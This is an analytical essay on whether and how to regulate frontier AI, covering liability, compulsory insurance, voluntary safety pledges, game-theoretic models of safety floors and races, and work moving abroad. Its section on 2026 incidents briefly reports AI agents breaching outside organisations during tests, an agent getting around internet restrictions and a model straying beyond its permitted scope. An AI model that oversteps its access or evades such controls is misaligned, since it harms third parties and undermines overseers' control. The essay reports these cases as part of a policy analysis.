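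Trout used AI developers' 2025 finances to assess whether they could pay a $20 billion liability. He found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but very plausible that the smaller start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. The largest start-ups have since become far more valuable. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put it at around $1.3 trillion in November 2026, after the company's shares began trading.

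The problem has therefore shrunk for the biggest developers, but victims can't count on recovering a developer's current market value. That value reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe big enough to produce a trillion-dollar claim would probably destroy most of those profits. If Anthropic's value fell by nine-tenths, victims could recover at most 13% of a $1 trillion claim.

Trout had expected the industry's main distortion to be judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, but he concluded that it wasn't. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because they believe they are in a race of historic importance. If he is right, larger damages awards and California's $1 million fines would change less than the arithmetic suggests,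 though a power to stop a release might still have an effect.

Lawsuits have other limits. Trout notes that in negligence cases, courts usually judge a company's care against the industry's best practice. If no developer takes a certain precaution, a victim will struggle to prove that skipping it was careless. Courts also have trouble with harms that are spread thinly over many people or have no clear chain of causes.

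The sceptics' best answer is that general law covers this area but is untested. Abbott points to a Justice Department investigation into the use of algorithmic software to fix rents, and to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into partnerships between AI companies. In both, officials used old laws against new conduct. Almost no court has yet ruled on a large loss caused by a frontier model. Judges might decide that some tests are so dangerous that the developer should pay for any resulting damage, even if it was careful. If a legislature replaced these lawsuits with a statute, it would never learn how judges would have ruled.

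That is a good reason for a new statute to leave the right to sue intact, and for trusting the courts with losses that a developer can afford. It doesn't help in the trillion-dollar case, where the victims could win every lawsuit and still collect only 5% of the damages they are owed.

### When insurance could close the gap

Insurance can make a developer pay for a disaster in advance. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $20 billion in harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $5 million a year, because it can't lose more than it owns. If it had to buy full cover at a fair price, it would pay $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the danger would then save it $10 million a year instead of $2.5 million, provided the insurer noticed the improvement and cut the premium. A safeguard that cost $8 million would therefore be worth buying only with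 the insurance.

But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Whether it improves safety depends on whether the insurer's inspections, conditions and premiums outweigh that effect. Trout cites pollution studies in which insurance appeared to reduce catastrophic accidents, such as oil spills, but sometimes seemed to make small, frequent ones worse.

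Developers are unlikely to buy enough cover by choice. A judgment-proof company has no financial reason to insure against losses that it would never pay. Trout also says that existing policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, nuclear and radiological harm and acts resembling war. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. That amount would make a large difference in some cases and hardly any in others:

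| Developer's worth | Harm | Share it could pay alone | Share with $20 billion of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% | 100% |
| $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% | 7% |

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory and expects that a poorly designed law would change almost nothing. Such a law would apply to many companies and many everyday harms, require only about $100 million of cover, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. It would also let the largest developers insure themselves through subsidiaries, which have little reason to challenge their owners.

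His preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. It would require at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong outside insurer. Because private insurers would probably refuse to sell that much, the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would force insurance companies to share the risk. There is a precedent in the American nuclear industry, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds.

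Cover of $2 billion would pay for only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar loss, so the plan's main benefit would have to come from the inspectors rather than from compensation. They would need to judge a new technology with hardly any record of losses, and insurers' history with such risks is mixed. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well but failed to anticipate the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The cost could also hurt competition. At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, which would be trivial for Alphabet but could bankrupt a small developer. Trout suggests lower requirements for smaller firms if the law covers them at all. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the paper.

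Insurance could therefore close the gap for losses of up to about $20 billion, but probably only if a law requires it. Mandatory insurance would be a form of AI regulation rather than an alternative to it, with private inspectors doing part of the regulator's work.

### The record of voluntary promises

Competition can lead companies to break a promise they would all like to keep. Suppose two developers are each considering a six-month pause to improve safety. If both pause, each earns $10 billion. If only one pauses, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. If neither pauses, accidents and public anger leave each with $6 billion. Each company earns more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and each earns $4 billion less than if both had. A law requiring both to pause would make both richer, as long as no third company outside the law took their customers.

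Public evidence that AI companies keep their voluntary promises is mixed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments drawn up by the White House, including testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting models' trained parameters, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

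These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its models well but withhold details that could help thieves. Some of the low scorers also do little model development, so the commitment to prevent model theft hardly suited them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, all scored at least 60%. The study gives good evidence that outsiders couldn't check many of the promises, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke them.

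A second set of promises produced a clearer failure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework. This result depends only on whether each framework was public, not on a researcher's scoring.

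Publishing a safety framework also guarantees little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. They acknowledge that low scores are natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were also no standardised outside audits of these frameworks.

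The best-known retreat came from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive gave the same reason, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

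Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections, Anthropic also promises to match them. The policy now only recommends stricter protections that would need the whole industry's cooperation. In the two-company example, the policy amounts to a promise to pause if the other company does.

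In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give several reasons not to treat the change as a simple broken promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. A footnote in the old policy already let the company relax its protections if a rival reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company wouldn't follow. Their defence of Anthropic's candour is persuasive, but it also helps the case for regulation, because if the industry's best-known safety pledge was never firm, the public had less protection than it seemed to have.

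California's SB 53 was already in force, but it didn't prevent the retreat because it lets developers loosen their frameworks. Fixing the problem Anthropic describes would take a law that sets a minimum standard for every competitor.

Companies do meet some of their voluntary goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, the company finished building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. The work also didn't require it to hold back a product, and competition would make that kind of promise the hardest to keep.

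### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two leading developers entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These were non-product accidents of the kind Trout had described a year earlier. The harm did not come from a product the victims had bought, and no customer could have prevented it by choosing a safer product.

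Both companies then held back work that they could legally have continued:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- The same month, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
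- In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, as reported in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).
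- On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January.

Anthropic's November decision to delay its next model by six weeks is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares still jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,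 2026). One day's share price can't show why investors were buying, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders will always force a company to hurry.

So competition doesn't rule out restraint, but the pauses leave several doubts about relying on it. Most of them came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself how long to wait and what would count as safe enough to resume. The head of Anthropic also doesn't think voluntary action is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He asked for laws that would let regulators block a release. He may be right, but Anthropic would benefit if the law made its rivals wait too.

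The 2026 incidents happened in a partly regulated industry, so they aren't a clean test of "no regulation" for either side. SB 53 had applied since January, and the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from 2 August. Critics of regulation can fairly point out that the laws already in force didn't prevent the incidents.

The pauses are just as hard to interpret, because companies may restrain themselves when they expect a law. Suppose a developer thinks that a strict law would cost it $20 billion, and that a well-publicised pause would cut the chance of that law from 30% to 20%. The pause would then save the company $2 billion in expected costs, even if its managers cared nothing about safety. That incentive would disappear if they expected no law regardless of what the company did. By September, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act and six companies had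 signed the White House Accord, so developers had good reason to think that lawmakers were watching. Trout cites research on other industries in which the threat of government action made private rules more effective. A better test would be whether developers kept pausing after Congress had credibly ruled out a federal law and overridden state laws.

### What a regulator can know

Even if markets, lawsuits and voluntary promises are not enough, a regulator might make things worse. Trout says that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry, and that a government agency, like insurers, would struggle to assess or price the risks.

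Developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An official who had to approve or reject a model would face the same uncertainty with less experience.

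An imperfect regulator may be worth having, depending on what it has to decide and how much is at stake. Suppose that 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a regulator's test catches 80% of those but wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. Over 100 models, it stops an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. If each dangerous model would do $20 billion in damage and each wrongly blocked one would have brought $500 million in benefits, the test prevents $32 billion in damage at a cost of $4.9 billion in lost benefits. If a dangerous model would do only $2 billion in damage, the test prevents $3.2 billion, which is less than the lost benefits, so the public is better off without it. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and that is a stronger objection to licensing than the fact that officials make mistakes.

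A regulator also has some advantages that don't require it to know more than the companies do. It can compare reports from every developer, while each company sees mainly its own. It doesn't lose sales when it finds that a model is dangerous, though companies may still influence its judgement. And it can borrow knowledge. Trout describes programmes in the nuclear industry that lend engineers to an outside body. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposals include independent evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.

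The knowledge premise is therefore easiest to defend for rules that require officials to know little. A duty to report a break-in doesn't require a regulator to predict which model will cause the next one. A minimum standard for safety testing requires regulators to have some idea of which tests work, and a licence requires them to judge each model before it is in wide use.

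## How a weak safety rule can make products less safe

A minimum safety standard can lower safety even when the regulator measures safety perfectly and every company obeys. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) derives this result from a mathematical model of two companies that build an AI product one after the other. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), which is broader than the finding, since the finding concerns weak standards that fall mainly on the second company. The equations below come from the paper's two 2025 versions.

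### Two companies and one product

The first company, the developer, trains a general-purpose model and decides how much to spend on making it safe. The second, the specialist, adapts the model for one use, such as advising patients, and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer finished product, and the two companies split the revenue. Before either company starts work, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer's model, the specialist's product, or both.

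Write β₀ for the safety of the developer's model and β₁ for the safety of the finished product. The two profits are:

- Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work at each company. Costs rise with the square of the work, so doubling a company's safety work quadruples its cost. If either company backs out, both earn nothing.

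The specialist moves last, so the developer plans around its response. Without a floor, the specialist adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁ of safety, after which further safety would cost more than it brings in. It adds this amount however safe the developer's model is, so any safety the developer adds reaches the customer in full. The developer's best level is then δ*r*/2*c*₀.

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

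### A floor that lowers safety

Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.40 for the specialist's product and none for the developer's model. The product already exceeds the floor, but the rule lets the developer leave the safety work to the specialist. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist would choose to add only 0.25, but the law requires 0.40. The specialist then receives 0.20, spends 0.16 and keeps 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The developer receives 0.20 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

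Without the rule, any cut in the developer's safety work would reduce the product's safety, and so its revenue, by the same amount. The rule makes the specialist cover any shortfall below 0.40, so if the developer cuts its safety work to zero, it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue.

With these numbers, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe. Below 0.375, cutting safety to the floor would lose the developer more revenue than it saved, so nothing changes. Above 0.50, the floor makes the product safer than it would have been without the rule. The worst floor is just above 0.375 and reduces the product's safety by a quarter. The table applies the same equations to several rules, with some figures rounded.

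| Rule | Safety of developer's model | Safety of finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist floor of 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist floor of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Specialist floor of 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
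| Developer floor of 0.50, specialist floor of 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone does make the product safer. The specialist bears the cost, because the developer does just enough safety work to stop the specialist from walking away and keeps the rest of the gain. A real company with no profit would probably leave the market, so the arrangement in those two rows might not last. In the table, the developer earns more under every specialist-only floor of 0.40 or higher than with no rule, which gives it a reason to lobby for rules on other companies' products.

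The range of harmful floors depends on how the companies split revenue. If the developer receives only a fifth, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50, because the developer was already doing little safety work. Letting the companies renegotiate doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the floor is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls from 0.50 to 0.49, a loss of 2%. The example proves that a floor can backfire, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss.

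### Floors that help both companies

The last row of the table has the same companies and costs as the others, but safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they would without a rule. Since both gain, one might expect them to agree on this outcome without a regulator.

The developer and the specialist can't rely on a promise, because the specialist moves last. Suppose the specialist promises to bring the product to 1.00, and the developer trusts it and raises its own model to 0.50. The specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding only its usual 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it kept the promise. The product would stop at 0.75, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the investment. A floor of 1.00 on the specialist makes the promise binding, and a floor of 0.50 on the developer stops it from taking advantage of the specialist's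 obligation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

The developer's floor doesn't have to be high to prevent backfiring. In the example, a floor of 0.25 would only require the developer to keep doing what it already does. The specialist would still add at least 0.25, so safety couldn't fall below 0.50 unless the regulator set the specialist's floor so high that a company gave up. A developer floor of 0.05 would be too low. If the specialist's floor were 0.40, the developer would make a profit of 0.1975 by doing the minimum, and safety would again fall to 0.40.

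### The two theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for companies with costs of this form. First, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always a safety floor for the specialist that is below the level the market would reach and makes the product less safe. Second, there is always a pair of floors, one for each company and slightly above what it would do without a rule, that makes the product safer and both companies richer.

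Both versions also model a second quality, performance, which companies can pay to improve. The earlier version studies its effect on backfiring mainly through simulations, and the later one adds general proofs. Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring remains possible whenever both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. The companies would do this only if work on one quality doesn't make the other too expensive. The second result also requires that work on one doesn't make the other too much cheaper. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits, and some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

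Both theorems establish that certain floors exist, but not that a legislature is likely to choose them. In the worked example, the companies abandon the product if the specialist's floor exceeds 2.0, and only a sixteenth of the range up to that point backfires. But legislatures don't choose floors at random. A common political compromise is to require slightly less than most companies already do, which is where the harmful range lies.

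### Testing the assumptions

The study is theoretical and has no data on how AI companies have responded to a real rule, so its usefulness for policy depends on how well its assumptions match the actual AI industry.

A safety floor can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in it, and no floor could reduce it. If they paid a fifth as much as in the example, the market would reach a safety level of only 0.10, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.10 would do harm. A floor of 0.30, which had no effect before, would then triple the product's safety. Whether a rule is "weak" therefore depends on how much safety the market already supplies. The market probably supplies little protection against the accidents Trout describes, in which the victims never dealt with the developer. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for the everyday reliability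 of a medical or legal product than for the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

The model assumes that the regulator can measure all of a product's safety, but a real regulator would probably use tests that cover only part of it. A developer could then cut safety measures that the tests don't cover, and the specialist would have no duty to replace them, so the total loss could be greater than in the example. The model also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, especially when its parameters are public.

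Better enforcement of a badly aimed rule can make it more harmful, because the developer may cut back on safety once it can count on the specialist to make up the shortfall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the specialist obeys the 0.40 floor, and no penalty if it doesn't. The developer would invest 0.025, and the product's safety would be 0.40 if the specialist obeyed and 0.275 if it didn't. If the chance of obedience were only 50%, the developer would go on investing 0.25, and safety would stay at 0.50. With these numbers, the developer cuts back only if the chance of obedience is above 80%.

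Assuming a single developer probably exaggerates the danger. Under the 0.40 floor, the specialist earns 0.04 if its developer invests nothing. A rival developer that invested 0.25 could offer the specialist a profit of 0.1875 and earn the same itself. The first developer couldn't outbid the rival by offering a larger share of revenue, because it and the specialist would make only 0.24 between them, while the rival and the specialist would make 0.375 and do more safety work. But there are few frontier developers, and a specialist that has built its product on one model may be slow to switch. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among developers and among specialists to later research.

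A weak safety floor can make a product less safe even when safety work costs the specialist much more than it costs the developer. If it cost the specialist four times as much, the market would reach a safety level of 0.3125 without a floor, but a floor of 0.20 would lower safety to 0.20. The developer would do only enough to keep the specialist in business. The result changes for work that the specialist can't do at any price, such as protecting the original model from theft or checking how it behaves inside the developer's own laboratory, because the developer can't pass that work on.

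### Rules on uses and rules on developers

Regulating only the uses of AI can leave out the companies that build the models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers first developed many of their tools for single-task systems, so the tools carry assumptions from that period. When one company builds and sells an X-ray screening system, a rule on screening also reaches the builder. But a medical chatbot may depend on a frontier model from a company that the medical rule does not cover.

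A single standard for many uses can also make products less safe, because a floor that is strict in one field can be weak in another. In an illustration with three specialists in different fields, Laufer and colleagues apply a floor of 1.2 to all three. Two of the three products become less safe, and so does the group as a whole. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer avoids the problem. Lawmakers still have reason to regulate uses, since a specialist may be the only company that knows how doctors will rely on its product. The 2026 primer *Mapping AI Policy* sensibly advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it.

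Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when the safety floor applies to the developer alone. In the table, such a floor raises safety from 0.50 to 0.75, though it cuts the developer's profit by a third while the specialist's rises. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois put their duties on developers, so the finding that weak regulation can backfire doesn't apply to them. The study isn't evidence for these laws either, because they require disclosure and set no minimum level of safety. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for safety frameworks would be closer to a developer floor.

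The EU's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, while those on high-risk uses have been delayed. Under the theoretical model, this current arrangement can't backfire. Once the duties on high-risk uses begin, the outcome will depend partly on whether the Commission's demands on developers are firm enough to stop them from leaving safety work to their customers.

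### A rule that slows a race

A strict rule on the right company can also be worse than no rule if it delays large benefits to prevent a small danger. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this with a model of a race for leadership in a field of AI. The first player to complete a number of development steps wins a large prize. Safe players pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move *s* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. At every step, an unsafe player may also be caught and lose that step's earnings.

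In the simulation, 100 players chose among three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and safe at first but then copying the rival's last move. Players tended to imitate whoever earned more, so profitable strategies spread. In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, two boundaries determine the outcome.

If all the players are unsafe, they finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The group would therefore do better with everyone safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

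The other boundary is the value that *p* must exceed for safe conduct to spread. An unsafe player takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player takes half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two kinds of rival, unsafe players therefore win three times as much as safe players. They also win *s* times as fast, but only with probability 1 − *p*. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

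If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries between the three regions are 0.33 and 0.78. The next table gives one example from each region, with rewards scaled so that a player's expected reward is 1 when both players are safe.

| Region | Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
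| Dilemma | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Innovation | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In the *compliance* region, setbacks are so likely that players choose safety anyway, and a rule changes nothing. In the *dilemma* region, a player gains by skipping precautions when a rival takes them, but everyone is worse off when all players skip them. A penalty that halved an unsafe player's expected reward would make safe conduct spread, and each player would end up with 1 instead of 0.6. In the *innovation* region, players are better off when all of them skip the precautions. A penalty that took away three-quarters of an unsafe player's expected reward would make everyone act safely, but each would end up with 1 instead of 1.2.

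In long races, by contrast, earnings along the way matter more than a distant prize. Han and colleagues find that safe conduct then often spreads by itself. If the risk is low, safe conduct can spread further than is good for the players, and policy should encourage more risk-taking.

These results hold when several players share the damage from a setback, but welfare is still measured by the players' average reward, which leaves out harm to outsiders. That is a serious omission for frontier AI, where the case for regulation rests largely on such harm. In the innovation example, being safe would be better for society if the harm to outsiders from each setback exceeded a third of the prize. Taken literally, the model would place almost any project with a 1% chance of disaster in the innovation region. But at that probability, being safe would be better if the harm to outsiders exceeded about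 16 times the prize, or roughly $800 billion for a $50 billion prize, so a possible trillion-dollar catastrophe would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

### What a regulator would need to know

To tell which region a race is in, a regulator would need to estimate how much skipping precautions speeds companies up, how likely a setback is, how much it would hurt outsiders, and how close the prize is. An error in the speed estimate alone can put a race in the wrong region. At a 50% risk of a setback, a race is in the dilemma region if skipping precautions makes a company 1.25 times as fast, but in the innovation region if it makes the company three times as fast.

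Time is the easiest of the four to measure. If building a model takes 24 weeks and safety work adds six, a company that skips the safety work is 1.25 times as fast. Developers could report such figures, and delays like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 give outsiders a rough idea of them. The chance of a disaster is much harder to estimate, because disasters are rare and, as Anthropic found with biological risks, test results can be unclear. Reports of near misses would help narrow the range of estimates.

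Players cut corners in both the dilemma region and the innovation region, so regulators can't tell from corner-cutting alone whether a penalty would help. Companies' statements about a rule that would bind all of them are more informative, because every player would gain from such a rule in the dilemma region and lose from it in the innovation region. If leading developers call for a binding limit on their own industry, that is some evidence of a dilemma, though it is weaker if the limit would also hurt their smaller rivals.

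## How rules can shift risk elsewhere or create false confidence

A safety rule can also increase risks outside its scope. Work may move to developers the rule doesn't cover, and safety staff may neglect a danger the law doesn't mention. An audit can make customers less careful, and limits on who may hold a powerful model can give too much power to those who do. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (1a3orn, 2023) illustrates most of these problems with short fictional stories. 1a3orn doesn't expect every story to come true, and some rule each other out, but expects more than one of the patterns to appear if governments regulate AI heavily.

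### Work that moves to less careful developers

In one of 1a3orn's stories, a frightened United States shuts down its AI companies and bans large clusters of AI chips. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues there and in China. Within one to four years the world faces the same danger as before, but the research now happens in countries that care less about safety. The safety work Americans did in the meantime turns out to be useless because the systems they worked on were far too weak.

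A less drastic rule can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose regulated firms do 80% of frontier work at a risk of 1.0 per unit, and other developers do 20% at a risk of 2.0, so the average risk is 1.2. A rule cuts the regulated firms' risk to 0.8. The average falls to 1.04 if no work moves, but rises to 1.28 if enough work moves to the other developers that they do 40% of it.

The rule breaks even when about 13 points move, a sixth of what the regulated firms were doing. To find that figure, divide the rule's total safety gain (80 × 0.2 = 16) by the extra risk on each point that moves (2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2). The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the other developers are:

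| Regulated firms' risk after the rule | Other developers' risk | Points of work that must move before the rule does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 27 |

These figures assume that the total amount of work stays the same. If the regulated firms lost 20 points, but only half of that work moved to other developers and the rest was never done, total risk would fall from 120 to 108. The public would also lose a tenth of the work and any benefits it would have brought.

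Legislators can limit displacement by basing rules on where a company sells its models instead of where it builds them. The EU's AI Act does this, so a company that moves its laboratory from Paris to Dubai must still comply if it sells to Europeans. But work can move without anyone relocating, because a customer who dislikes the safeguards on a large developer's model can switch to a developer whose revenue is below California's threshold.

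### The evidence on relocation

AI companies have often warned that rules could drive them away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives several examples. The head of OpenAI said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU. OpenAI later told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly based on how clear the rules are and how easy they are to follow. In a Tech Nation survey, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate, but because of energy supply rather than safety rules.

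These are warnings and intentions, not actual relocations. OpenAI stayed in Europe and signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. The Tech Nation survey covered technology founders generally, and its report also cited shortages of skilled staff and of capital for growing companies. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

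So there is little reason to think the current frontier laws have moved much work abroad. They are also a weak test of the theory, because no company would move a laboratory to avoid publishing a framework and risking a $1 million fine. The heavy rules that 1a3orn has in mind, such as a ban or a long wait for a licence, would be a much stronger reason to leave.

### The race with China

Some opponents of regulation think a rule can do harm even if AI development doesn't move elsewhere. They argue that if American developers slow down while Chinese developers don't, China will take the lead, and a rival government will control the most powerful AI. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument in 2025, when he said that the United States should beat China through innovation and not burden its developers with European-style rules.

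Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three premises: that a lead gained by skipping safety rules would last, that the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first would add more to national security than the rush would take away.

Abiri's evidence for the first premise is that American leads have been short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri attributes the short leads to cheaper training, researchers changing jobs, and companies publishing or leaking their models.

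These figures are from early 2025, and gaps on a test shrink as the best models approach full marks. Both sides of the argument can also cite them, because a lead that soon disappears is worth less, as Abiri says, but a small lead is easier to lose through a delay.

The kind of delay matters more than its length. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead. If a rule holds each finished model for six weeks while work on the next one continues, their lead in released models falls to 20 weeks and stays there. If the rule instead adds six weeks to the development of every model, the delays add up and the lead is gone by the fifth model.

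China regulates its own AI developers, contrary to what the race argument usually assumes. Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. But China has also loosened its rules to help its companies. The final version of its 2023 measures dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Because the measures deal mainly with content, they can slow a Chinese developer without making its models much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

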